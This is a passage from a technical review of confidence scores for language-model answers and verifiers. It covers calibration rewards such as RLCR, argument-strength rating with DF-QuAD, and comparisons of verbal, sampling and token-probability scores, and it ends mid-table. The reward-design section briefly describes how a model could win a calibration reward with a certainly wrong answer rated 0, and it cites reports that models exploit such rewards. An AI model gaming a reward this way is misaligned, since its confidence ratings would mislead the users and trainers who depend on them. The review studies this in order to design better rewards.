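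The plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%. The AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the study failed under its registered rules. In hindsight, it failed because the filter had removed almost every low-confidence example, so writing 95 each time was the best way to fit the data.

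Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which he had not preregistered and reports as exploratory. The AUROC rose to 0.774. It stayed at 0.501 in a control that shuffled the same ratings among the questions, so the gain came from matching ratings to questions and not from practice with the format. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%. It fell just as much when all the training answers were correct, so the wrong answers in the training data were probably not the main cause.

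The new ratings were almost all 5 or 95. Answers rated 5 were right 22.3% of the time and those rated 95 were right 77.1% of the time, so the model had learned to separate mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones, but its ratings were far too extreme. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples and concludes that the training kept about three quarters of that signal. The comparison is misleading because the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the samples were correct, which requires the answer key. An ordinary agreement rate also counts repeated wrong answers as agreement, so it would do worse.

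#### Rewarding calibration

Fine-tuning of this kind fixes the target rating for each answer beforehand. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write its own answer and rating, then rewards it for both. Damani and colleagues use the reward

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated rating as a probability. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A right answer rated 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong one rated 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong one rated 0.1 earns −0.01.

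If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

E[R] = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when the rating q equals the true probability p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be right. Both terms are necessary. With the calibration term alone, a model could get a perfect reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and rating it 0. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score causes a similar problem, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a certainly wrong answer rated 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models do exploit badly chosen confidence rewards on practical datasets.

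*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by considering a user who accepts an answer only if its rating is at least some threshold t. Averaging a suitable reward for that decision over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the reward above, so a model trained on it should suit both cautious and less cautious users.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. The last column gives the average calibration error on six other datasets.

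| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, rated by a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the rating useless. The model was wrong on 37% of the questions, so the second row is what it would score by writing 100% every time. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point, but it improved the rating less as a way to separate right answers from wrong ones. A constant rating of 62% would have a Brier score of about 0.235, not far above RLCR's 0.21. On mathematics problems the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, but the AUROC of 0.67 was well below the 0.78 of a separate classifier. The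 researchers trained that classifier, in effect a discriminative verifier, from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, so using it means running two large models.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it rates its confidence. Without the analysis, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03. Adding the same analysis to the model trained only for right answers barely helped, lowering the ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

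#### Training from a model that never writes low numbers

RLCR did not improve discrimination in a later test. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained for reasoning. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise. The model's average rating became more accurate, but its ratings did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its mean rating was only 9.7% lower.

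They blame the ratings that the model wrote before training. In Qwen3-8B and two other models, fewer than 5% of ratings were below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the replies it samples, so it can't reward a rating of 20 that the model never writes. For a single choice among ratings, the gradient is

∂J/∂η_i = π_i (u_i − J)

where η_i is the logit of rating i, π_i its probability, u_i its expected reward and J the average reward. A rating with a probability of 0.001 gets a tiny push even if it would earn far more than the usual one.

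Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target rating is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The researchers then select equal numbers of answers for every target value, so low ratings are as common as high ones. They train the model on the ratings of all answers, but on the reasoning of only the right ones. Cacioli's failed experiment used much the same training, but without this precaution against learning wrong solutions.

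Starting from CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement-learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar. The best reward to use afterwards is less clear. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds a rating of the reasoning to the rating of the answer. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also rewards a model for spreading out its ratings across questions, found that dropping the squared-error term made little difference or even helped.

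All these experiments trained models to rate their own answers. The same reward would work for a verifier, with y set to whether its verdict matched a human label. With most sets of solutions, the training examples would first have to be chosen carefully, because a verifier that is right 95% of the time gives few verdicts that deserve a low rating.

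## Rating the strength of an argument

Argument strength is how well an argument's premises support its conclusion. Unlike verdicts, arguments rarely come with labels to check their ratings against, and knowing whether the conclusion is true does not show how strong the argument is.

The odd-number solution that checks three cases is a weak argument for a true claim. If a verifier rates this argument at 0.9 because the claim is true, it has rated the claim instead of the argument. A strong argument can also have a false conclusion, as when a doctor reasons carefully from every available symptom to the wrong diagnosis.

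Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities, offers a more exact definition. Evidence E supports a claim H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, count one piece of evidence as stronger than another if it leaves H more probable. That comparison works only when both pieces of evidence concern the same claim. If one argument raises a claim's probability from 0.95 to 0.96 and another raises a different claim's probability from 0.10 to 0.60, the first claim ends up more probable, even though the second argument produced a much larger increase.

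Persuasiveness is the effect of an argument on an audience. A confident tone or a famous name can increase it without adding support, and the same argument may convince one reader but not another.

Repeating an argument doesn't make it strong either. Suppose a generator writes the three-case argument in all ten samples. The argument is poor, but the agreement rate is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, the best possible values. Suppose another generator proves the result by induction in four samples, by pairing the first and last terms in three, and by a picture of a growing square in three. If the software treats these as three meanings, the entropy is 1.09, so the second generator looks much less certain even though all ten of its proofs are sound.

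### Inductive arguments about an unknown property

Psychologists can keep the truth of a conclusion from affecting ratings of an argument's strength by using a property that nobody can look up. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, used arguments such as "robins have property P, so all birds have property P". They told participants to accept the stated facts and judge how well these supported the claim. Since P could be anything, a model can't use facts about birds to determine whether the conclusion is true.

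In the first experiment, 110 people and two models compared 792 pairs of arguments. GPT-4 wrote its preference on a six-point scale. GPT-3.5 returned token probabilities, from which the researchers computed an expected score on the same scale. Like people, GPT-4 rated an argument from a typical bird as stronger than one from a penguin, and rated a property as more likely to carry over between similar animals. GPT-3.5's scores showed few of these patterns and seemed to depend mostly on the order of the two arguments. Because each model had a different type of score, we can't tell from this experiment which type is better.

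GPT-4 failed on arguments that an extra premise should weaken. People tend to find "flies have P, so bees have P" stronger than "flies and orangutans have P, so bees have P", because the orangutans suggest that P has nothing to do with being an insect. GPT-4 preferred the longer argument, and in its written reasoning it often treated any additional example as additional support.

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues collected ratings from 0 to 100 for 1,168 single arguments. For conclusions about one kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4's ratings followed human ratings nearly as well as a psychological model built for this task. For arguments from one mammal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings had no correlation with human ratings, and GPT-3.5 did better. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 less likely to go beyond established facts.

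### Argumentative language models

Later work mostly tests argument ratings on claims whose truth is known. An *argumentative language model*, or ArgLLM, is a system that decides whether a claim is true by rating arguments for and against it. The version in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* works in three steps:

1. A language model writes one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. At depth 2, it also writes a supporting and an attacking argument for each of these, which makes seven statements including the claim.
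2. The model rates each argument from 0% to 100%. The claim gets a *base score*, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own rating of the claim.
3. A fixed formula combines the ratings into a final strength for the claim. Above 0.5 the verdict is "true", and otherwise it is "false".

The formula is called *DF-QuAD*, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first combines the strengths v_1 to v_n of all the arguments on one side:

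F(v_1, ..., v_n) = 1 − (1 − v_1) × ... × (1 − v_n)

A side with no arguments gets 0. If s is the result for the supporters, a the result for the attackers and v_0 the base score, the final strength is

v_0 + (1 − v_0) × (s − a) if s ≥ a

v_0 − v_0 × (a − s) if s < a

If the base score is 0.5, the supporting argument is rated 0.8 and the attacking argument is rated 0.6, the strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the verdict is "true". Swapping the two ratings gives a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the verdict is "false".

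At depth 2, the formula starts from the outermost arguments. Suppose the attacking argument at 0.6 has a supporter at 0.2 and an attacker at 0.7. Its strength falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75.

With a base of 0.5 and one argument on each side, both lines of the formula reduce to 0.5 + 0.5 × (s − a), so the verdict depends only on which argument has the higher rating. Ratings of 0.8 and 0.6 lead to the same verdict as 0.51 and 0.50, so accuracy in this setting does not measure calibration.

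This changes when the model estimates the base score. If it rates the claim at 0.9, the attacking argument has to be rated at least 0.44 higher than the supporting one to bring the claim's strength down to 0.5. Most verdicts will then follow the model's rating of the claim, however it rates the arguments.

DF-QuAD also treats every argument as new support. Three arguments rated 0.5 combine to 0.875, even if they are the same poor argument in different words. Adding a supporter can never weaken a claim, so the rule couldn't reproduce the human judgment about flies and orangutans.

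#### What the ratings are good for

The design is appealing because a user can see which ratings produced a verdict and change them. In one example, a user lowered an attacking argument's rating from 0.9 to 0.5 because its reasoning was fallacious, which corrected the verdict from "false" to "true". The formula guarantees that raising the rating of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength. However, the language model doesn't explain the ratings it gives.

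The arguments did not make the verdicts more accurate overall. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly. The argumentative version reached 80–83% when it started from the model's own rating of the claim and 74–76% when it started from 0.5.

The researchers prompted the model to rate how compelling a case the argument makes for or against the claim, taking into account the argument's "correctness, accuracy and truthfulness". Either a false premise or a weak inference can therefore lower the rating. The researchers expected people to disagree about argument strength, so they judged the ratings by whether they led to correct verdicts on claims. This avoids human labelling, but it penalises a verifier for correctly giving a high rating to a good argument for a false claim.

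### Direct ratings and three sampling scores

A written rating is one of several ways to do step 2. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues compared it with three scores based on repeated sampling. For each score, the model wrote ten samples and software measured how much they varied. The less they varied, the higher the argument scored.

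Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. The other two methods use a second model that compares pairs of texts and produces one logit for "the first implies the second" and another for "the first contradicts the second".

*Eccentricity* turns the first logit into a probability and uses it as the similarity between two samples. The software treats the samples as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar ones, and computes coordinates for each from the network's structure (the eigenvectors of its graph Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues). Samples with similar content get nearby coordinates. If v_j is the position of sample j and v_mean the average position, the uncertainty is

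U = sqrt( sum_j ‖v_j − v_mean‖² )

*LUQ*, short for long-text uncertainty quantification, compares implication only with contradiction:

similarity = exp(l_entail) / (exp(l_entail) + exp(l_contradict))

It averages this over pairs of samples, and a higher average means less uncertainty. The original method splits texts into sentences, but Zhou and colleagues used a simpler version that compares whole texts.

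Eccentricity and LUQ can disagree about how similar two arguments for the same side are. Suppose two proofs of the odd-number formula get a logit of 1 for implication, −2 for contradiction and 3 for "neither". Eccentricity uses an implication probability of 0.12, so the proofs look dissimilar. LUQ ignores "neither", which raises the probability to 0.95 and makes them look similar.

#### The results

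Zhou and colleagues used three sets of 500 claims: common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), questions that take several steps of reasoning (StrategyClaim) and medical exam questions (MedClaim). Half of the claims in each set were true. They tested each set with three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini), two depths and two kinds of base score, for a total of 36 configurations. They ran semantic entropy in only 24 of these, because the software needed token probabilities that it could not get from GPT-4o mini.

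The table averages their accuracy figures by type of base score. The estimated base score always came from a direct prompt, whichever method was used to rate the arguments.

| Method for rating arguments | Accuracy, base of 0.5 | Accuracy, estimated base | Best in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 64.4% | 68.3% | 25 of 36 |
| LUQ | 57.4% | 67.2% | 10 of 36 |
| Eccentricity | 50.8% | 64.4% | 1 of 36 |
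| Semantic entropy (Llama and Gemma only) | 54.3% | 63.7% | 1 of 24 |
| Direct prompting (Llama and Gemma only) | 62.2% | 64.6% | |

The wins add up to 37 because direct prompting and LUQ tied once. In the 11 configurations where direct prompting wasn't best, it was never significantly worse than the best method. It trailed by at most 2.8 percentage points, while its largest lead over the next method was 14.6.

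The neutral base gives the clearer test because the arguments alone decide the verdict. Direct prompting was best or tied for best in 16 of the 18 configurations with a neutral base, but in only 9 of the 18 with an estimated base. An estimated base can hide poor ratings of the arguments. For Gemma on TruthfulClaim at depth 1, semantic entropy was right 51.6% of the time with a neutral base, barely better than chance. With an estimated base it reached 74.6%, the best result of the four methods, but nearly all of that accuracy must come from the model's rating of the claim.

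#### Why direct prompting did better

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the meanings of long, contentious arguments are hard to compare, and that a direct prompt can use what the model knows. They also blame the way they rescaled the sampling scores. DF-QuAD needs numbers between 0 and 1, so they sorted the values of each sampling score into 20 equally filled bins and spaced the bins evenly over that range.

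The rescaling can't explain much of the gap at depth 1 with a base of 0.5. In that setting, only the order of the two scores matters, and binning preserves the order unless both scores fall into the same bin, which would happen to about one pair in 20 if the scores were unrelated. Rescaling matters more with an estimated base, because it spreads out the scores even if they contain no information. Two unrelated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 would overturn a base score of 0.9 about 15% of the time.

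A simpler explanation is that the sampling scores measure whether the model writes similar arguments each time, as with the poor argument repeated ten times, not how strong an argument is. Eccentricity's 50.8% is what one would expect if this similarity were unrelated to which side is right. LUQ did better, perhaps because it doesn't treat two compatible arguments as a sign of uncertainty. With the direct prompt, the model sees both the argument and the claim and rates how well the argument supports the claim.

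Written ratings may also have an unfair advantage. If a model treats a claim as true, it can rate the supporting argument higher for that reason alone, and this can improve its score because the test checks only the verdict on the claim. The result is good evidence that written ratings help to decide whether claims are true, but much weaker evidence that they measure how well an argument supports a claim.

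Direct prompting was not well calibrated either. It had the best Brier score in 18 of the 36 configurations, more than any other method. But in 11, all with Llama or Gemma, its Brier score was above 0.25, so always predicting 0.5 would have done better.

All three models are small, Zhou and colleagues ran each configuration once, and an accuracy near 65% on 500 claims has a standard error of about two percentage points. The comparison also omits two obvious alternatives that the original ArgLLM paper proposes for future work. One averages several sampled ratings of the same argument, and the other calculates an expected score from the probabilities of the rating tokens. Both would keep the question about support. Direct prompting beat three measures of variation between arguments, but that doesn't show that it would beat either of these methods.

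### Comparing arguments and training the ratings

Isolated ratings can tie or drift, so Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, add direct comparisons. A judge model compares every supporting argument with every attacking one and picks the more persuasive. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the results into a strength θ for each argument, such that

P(a beats b) = θ_a / (θ_a + θ_b)

The strengths add up to 1, and the system blends them with the original ratings τ:

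new rating = (1 − λ) × τ + λ × θ

Suppose both arguments have a rating of 0.6 and λ is 0.5. With only one comparison, the winner's θ is 1 and the loser's is 0, so their new ratings are 0.8 and 0.3. A claim with a base of 0.5 then moves to 0.75. If λ is 1, the claim's strength becomes 1 or 0, so the judge's choice alone determines the verdict.

Wadhwa and colleagues report higher accuracy than the original ArgLLM design. They also got substantially better results when a separate 70-billion-parameter model judged the arguments than when a model judged its own, and they attribute the difference to a model's bias towards its own work. That explanation is uncertain because the separate judge was also a stronger model in most of these tests. Because they ask the judge which argument is more persuasive, a bad argument may beat a good one if it is better written.

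A model can be trained to score arguments instead of relying on a prompt. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) pass a model's argument scores through DF-QuAD and train the model to minimise the squared difference between the result and the claim's label, which is 1 for true, 0 for false and 0.5 for uncertain. They report that this outperforms earlier argumentative methods on two datasets and is competitive with asking a model directly.

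This training makes the scores better at predicting labels, but not necessarily at measuring support. If a claim is true, raising a supporting argument's score always lowers the loss, so training would raise the three-case argument's score. To counter this, the loss can include a penalty for giving paraphrases of the same argument different scores, and another for scores that break a given ranking of arguments.

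The added "uncertain" verdict, for strengths near the middle of the scale, can mean either that the evidence conflicts or that it is lacking. Two opposing arguments rated 0.9 leave the claim at 0.5, and so do two rated 0.1. A user would need to look at the individual ratings to tell the two cases apart.

### Confidence under stronger and weaker evidence

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o science questions along with evidence of varying quality. They then measured the models' confidence in the answer to see whether it rose as the evidence got stronger.

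In the main test, both versions of the evidence contained the right answer. The stronger version came from a reputable source, gave more detail, was more recent or described a controlled experiment. The weaker version came from an anonymous post, gave less detail, was older or described a casual observation. Verbal confidence was significantly higher with the stronger evidence (p = 0.015), and so was the agreement rate across repeated answers (p = 0.038). The token probability of the answer did not differ significantly (p = 0.758).

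These tests compare averages for each model and type of evidence, which apparently gives only eight pairs, so the last result doesn't prove that argument strength has no effect on token probability. The result for repeated sampling is also fragile. In an additional test with Gemini 1.5 Flash, verbal confidence rose with all four kinds of stronger evidence, but the agreement rate fell slightly with three of them.

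Higher confidence didn't always come with higher accuracy. When Gemini received more detailed evidence, its verbal confidence rose from 0.944 to 0.976 while its accuracy fell from 87% to 79.5%.

Kim and colleagues also wrote "coincidental" evidence, in which someone reaches the right answer by guessing or from a vague memory. This is closer to a weak argument for a true claim. The table shows mean confidence on the science questions.

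| Model and score | No evidence | Sound explanation | Lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, verbal | 0.851 | 0.943 | 0.835 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, token probability | 0.671 | 0.781 | 0.785 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreement rate | 0.874 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| GPT-4o, verbal | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.902 |
| GPT-4o, token probability | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o, agreement rate | 0.872 | 0.968 | 0.959 |

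Token probability and the agreement rate rose about as much for a lucky guess as for a sound explanation. This isn't surprising, since both texts contain the answer and the model only has to repeat it. Only verbal confidence distinguished the two, and it didn't always do so. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a verbal confidence of 0.988 when the evidence reached the right answer by wrong reasoning and 0.998 when the reasoning was correct.

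All these scores measure confidence in the answer. To rate an argument with them, one would have to subtract the model's confidence without the evidence from its confidence with it, and even that difference can be misleading. An irrelevant passage should leave confidence unchanged, but adding one lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's verbal confidence on the science questions from 0.851 to 0.714.

### Agreement with human judges

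The most direct test is to compare a model's ratings with people's. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on comparing arguments by their logic, rhetoric and contribution to a debate. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 with human judges, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The argument strengths inferred from its choices correlated with those inferred from human choices at 0.33 to 0.48.

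Rating a single argument may be harder. *ArgBench* (2026) includes a task in which models label an argument low, average or high on a given quality. Three open-weight models had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.50, while random guessing would score about 0.33 if the labels were equally common. Part of the failure may be technical, because one of the models did not finish its reasoning on 76% of its argument-quality cases. According to the paper, quality also often depends on the audience, which limits how closely any model could match the labels.

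*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) used policy arguments that an earlier study had classified as strong or weak. The ratings of o3-mini and a Mistral model partly matched this classification on one topic, while only Gemini 2.0 Flash's did on the other.

The most capable model in Kim and colleagues' study was GPT-4o, and Zhou and colleagues used no model larger than GPT-4o mini. Both are far behind the frontier models of 2026, so the results may not hold for current models. Neither study included human ratings of the arguments. A better experiment would use strong and weak arguments for both true and false claims, with people labelling their strength. It would then compare a current model's written ratings, repeated ratings and expected scores on the same arguments.

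## Studies that compare the scores on the same judgments

Written ratings did best when models rated arguments, but on tasks with an answer key, each of the three scores has come first in at least one study. The studies disagree partly because they use different tasks and models, and partly because they treat tied scores differently.

### Five scores for classification

In classification, a model picks one label from a fixed list, much as a verifier picks a verdict. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four classification datasets. Two contain film reviews, which the model labels as positive or negative (SST-2, 872 reviews) or on a five-step scale (SST-5, 2,210 reviews). The third has 6,000 questions, which the model sorts into ten topics. The fourth has 8,604 pairs of search queries and products from Amazon. This task is closest to a verifier's work because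 the model judges how well each product matches the query.

They compared five scores:

- *Verbal rating*: from 0 to 100, written with the label.
- *Two guesses*: the rating of the top label when the model guesses two.
- *Agreement rate*: over four samples, drawn at temperature 1.
- *Mean of four ratings*: the average verbal rating over four such samples.
- *Token probability*: of the label, with a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence.

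Qwen3-32B used only eight different values for its ratings on SST-2 (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of the ratings were 95.

#### The accuracy-rejection curve

An *accuracy-rejection curve* plots the accuracy of the remaining labels against the share discarded, as a user discards the least certain labels first. A useful score makes the curve rise. The area under the curve, AUARC, is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the user has discarded every label.

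With eight ratings, there are few possible thresholds for discarding labels. On SST-2, one threshold discarded 23.6% of the labels and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next threshold discarded 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. A user who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to use the second threshold.

The area under the curve depends on how the software interpolates between cuts. *Stepwise interpolation* keeps the accuracy at 97.9% until the next cut. *Linear interpolation* raises it in a straight line to 98.7%, as if each extra discarded label brought part of the gain. The table gives both areas for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four datasets, and the number of tokens used relative to asking for the label alone.

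| Score | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Verbal rating | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Mean of four ratings | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |

(For two guesses, the paper prints a stepwise area of 0.731 in one place and 0.734 in another.)

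The agreement rate is the best score with linear interpolation and the worst with stepwise interpolation. Most of the difference probably comes from the end of the curve. Suppose a score gives every label the same value and 65% of the labels are right. The score can't rank the labels, so the stepwise area is 0.65. Linear interpolation draws a line from 0.65 up to the conventional endpoint of 1, which gives an area of 0.825. Random scores had an area of 0.652 in this study, which suggests that the labels were about 65% accurate. A constant score would therefore have scored higher than all five methods under linear interpolation. An agreement rate from four samples has only four possible values and is nearly constant if the samples usually all agree.

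Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation, which is clearly better than linear interpolation. It penalizes tied scores slightly too much, because a user can discard part of a tied group at random. If the tied labels are less accurate than those rated above them, discarding at random produces a curve between the stepwise and linear ones. AUROC avoids this problem by giving ties half credit. The agreement rate also ranks last on AUROC, but the verbal rating ranks above token probability on AUROC and below it on stepwise AUARC. The prompts also differed, so the methods did not always score the same labels, and AUARC rises with label accuracy as well as with the quality of the score.

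Several earlier studies used linear interpolation, according to their public code, often because a general-purpose function in a popular library does so by default. Some published results that favour sampling methods with few samples may therefore be artefacts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same reversal. With stepwise interpolation, its agreement rate fell from first place (0.814) to last (0.703), and the mean of four ratings came first (0.790). Token probabilities weren't available.

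Merdjanovska and colleagues repeated the tests with reasoning turned on. The AUROC of Qwen's token probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to chance. The AUROC of the verbal rating hardly changed, at 0.659, and that of the agreement rate improved to 0.622.

#### Weighting the written digits

A written rating of 95 doesn't show how close the model came to writing something else. Merdjanovska and colleagues recover some of this information with a hybrid score they call *verbalization logprobs*, which weights each possible digit by its token probability:

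score = sum_d 10d × p_tens(d) + sum_d d × p_units(d)

Here d runs from 0 to 9, and p_tens and p_units are the model's probabilities for the two digits.

Suppose the model writes 95 for two different labels. For label A, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7, 8 with probability 0.2 and 7 with probability 0.1, so it contributes 63 + 16 + 7 = 86. The units digit is 5 with probability 0.8, 8 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.1, so it contributes 4 + 0.8 + 0 = 4.8, and the hybrid score is 90.8. For label B, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.98 and 8 with probability 0.02, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1, so the hybrid score is 89.8 + 5.3 = 95.1. The hybrid therefore ranks B above A, although their verbal ratings are the same.

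The result is approximate because the model computes the probabilities for the units digit after it has written a 9. If it had written an 8, it might have favoured a different units digit. An exact average would need another run for each possible tens digit. For label A, the error can't exceed about 1.4 points. The formula also requires each digit to be a single token, and it doesn't cover a rating of 100, which needs a separate rule.

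The hybrid raised the number of distinct scores on SST-2 from 8 to 630. Its stepwise AUARC averaged 0.736 over the four datasets, compared with 0.713 for the verbal rating, and it required no extra computation. The mean of four ratings performed about the same but required four times as much computation.

Ranking improved much less. AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670, while two guesses reached 0.689. Splitting ties at random would raise the stepwise area but leave AUROC unchanged on average, so part of the 2.3-point gain may come from having more thresholds rather than better ranking.

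The SST-2 example supports this suspicion. With the hybrid score, a user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. But the published figures imply that the tied group between the two cuts held 140 reviews with about seven errors. Discarding about 24 of those reviews at random would bring accuracy to 98% on average, with about 26% of all labels discarded. So at this threshold, the hybrid score did no better than chance at choosing among reviews with the same rating. This is one threshold on the smallest dataset, but it shows that a new score needs a comparison with random tie-breaking.

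### When a self-check beats the likelihood

A model already assigns a likelihood to the answer it chooses. Asking it whether that answer is correct takes another call, which is worthwhile only if this self-check ranks right answers above wrong ones better than the likelihood does. Phalod tested this with five small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The scores measure confidence in an answer, although the self-check score comes from the model's verdict on whether the answer is correct.

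Phalod computed each option's likelihood both by averaging and by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, then applied a softmax over the options to get probabilities. The self-check is P(True). The table gives AUROCs for the default prompt. The difference is the self-check's AUROC minus that of the average likelihood, with a 95% interval from resampling the questions.

| Dataset and model | Average likelihood | Self-check | Difference (95% interval) | Summed likelihood |
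|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | +0.212 (0.173 to 0.253) | 0.693 |
| ARC, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | +0.208 (0.164 to 0.251) | 0.693 |
| ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | +0.331 (0.293 to 0.369) | 0.753 |
| ARC, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | +0.041 (−0.015 to 0.095) | 0.537 |
| ARC, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | −0.049 (−0.100 to 0.002) | 0.533 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.608 | +0.018 (−0.038 to 0.071) | 0.659 |
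| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 | −0.063 (−0.120 to −0.008) | 0.634 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 | +0.073 (0.020 to 0.129) | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 | −0.199 (−0.273 to −0.128) | 0.503 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.494 | −0.121 (−0.183 to −0.060) | 0.578 |

The self-check was clearly better than the average likelihood for three models on ARC. On TruthfulQA, it was clearly better for one model and clearly worse for three. For TinyLlama, wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones.

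The average likelihood is a weak baseline on ARC, where its AUROC was close to 0.5 for every model. Averaging also brings the options' scores closer together. If two ten-token options have total log-probabilities of −10 and −15, their averages are −1 and −1.5. A softmax over the totals gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 0.993, while a softmax over the averages gives it only 0.62.

The self-check has a smaller lead over the summed likelihood on ARC, between 0.07 and 0.13 for the same three models, and it scores lower on TruthfulQA for all five. The comparison isn't exact because the self-check rates answers selected by average likelihood, which may differ from those selected by summed likelihood.

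Even where the self-check ranks answers better, the better score to use depends on how many questions the user wants answered. When Qwen2.5-7B answered only the half of the ARC questions with the highest scores, 12.1% of the answers were wrong with the self-check and 14.8% with the summed likelihood. When it answered 80% of the questions, the error rates were 27.1% with the self-check and 23.5% with the summed likelihood. Part of that reversal may come from the summed likelihood choosing better answers.

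The wording of the check affected the TruthfulQA results most and hardly changed the ARC results. When Phalod presented the task as auditing an answer, the difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA went from −0.063 to +0.010 (interval −0.046 to 0.063).

Phalod suggests that a model may detect a slip in its reasoning but not a false belief, because the same belief affects both the answer and the check. This remains a guess because the two datasets differ in other ways, but it agrees with what Tan and colleagues found for errors that a model repeats in every sample.

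### Comparisons in question answering

Two studies from 2025 tested verbal, sampling and token scores on questions with mostly short answers, and both found that verbal scores performed worst. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), questions about a passage (SQuAD), trivia (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K), scoring about 300 to 1,000 answers per dataset and method. The table gives the AUROC.

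| Dataset | One verbal rating | Five ratings combined | Similarity of five samples | Sequence probability | Probability and similarity combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.646 | 0.636 | | 0.673 | 0.687 |
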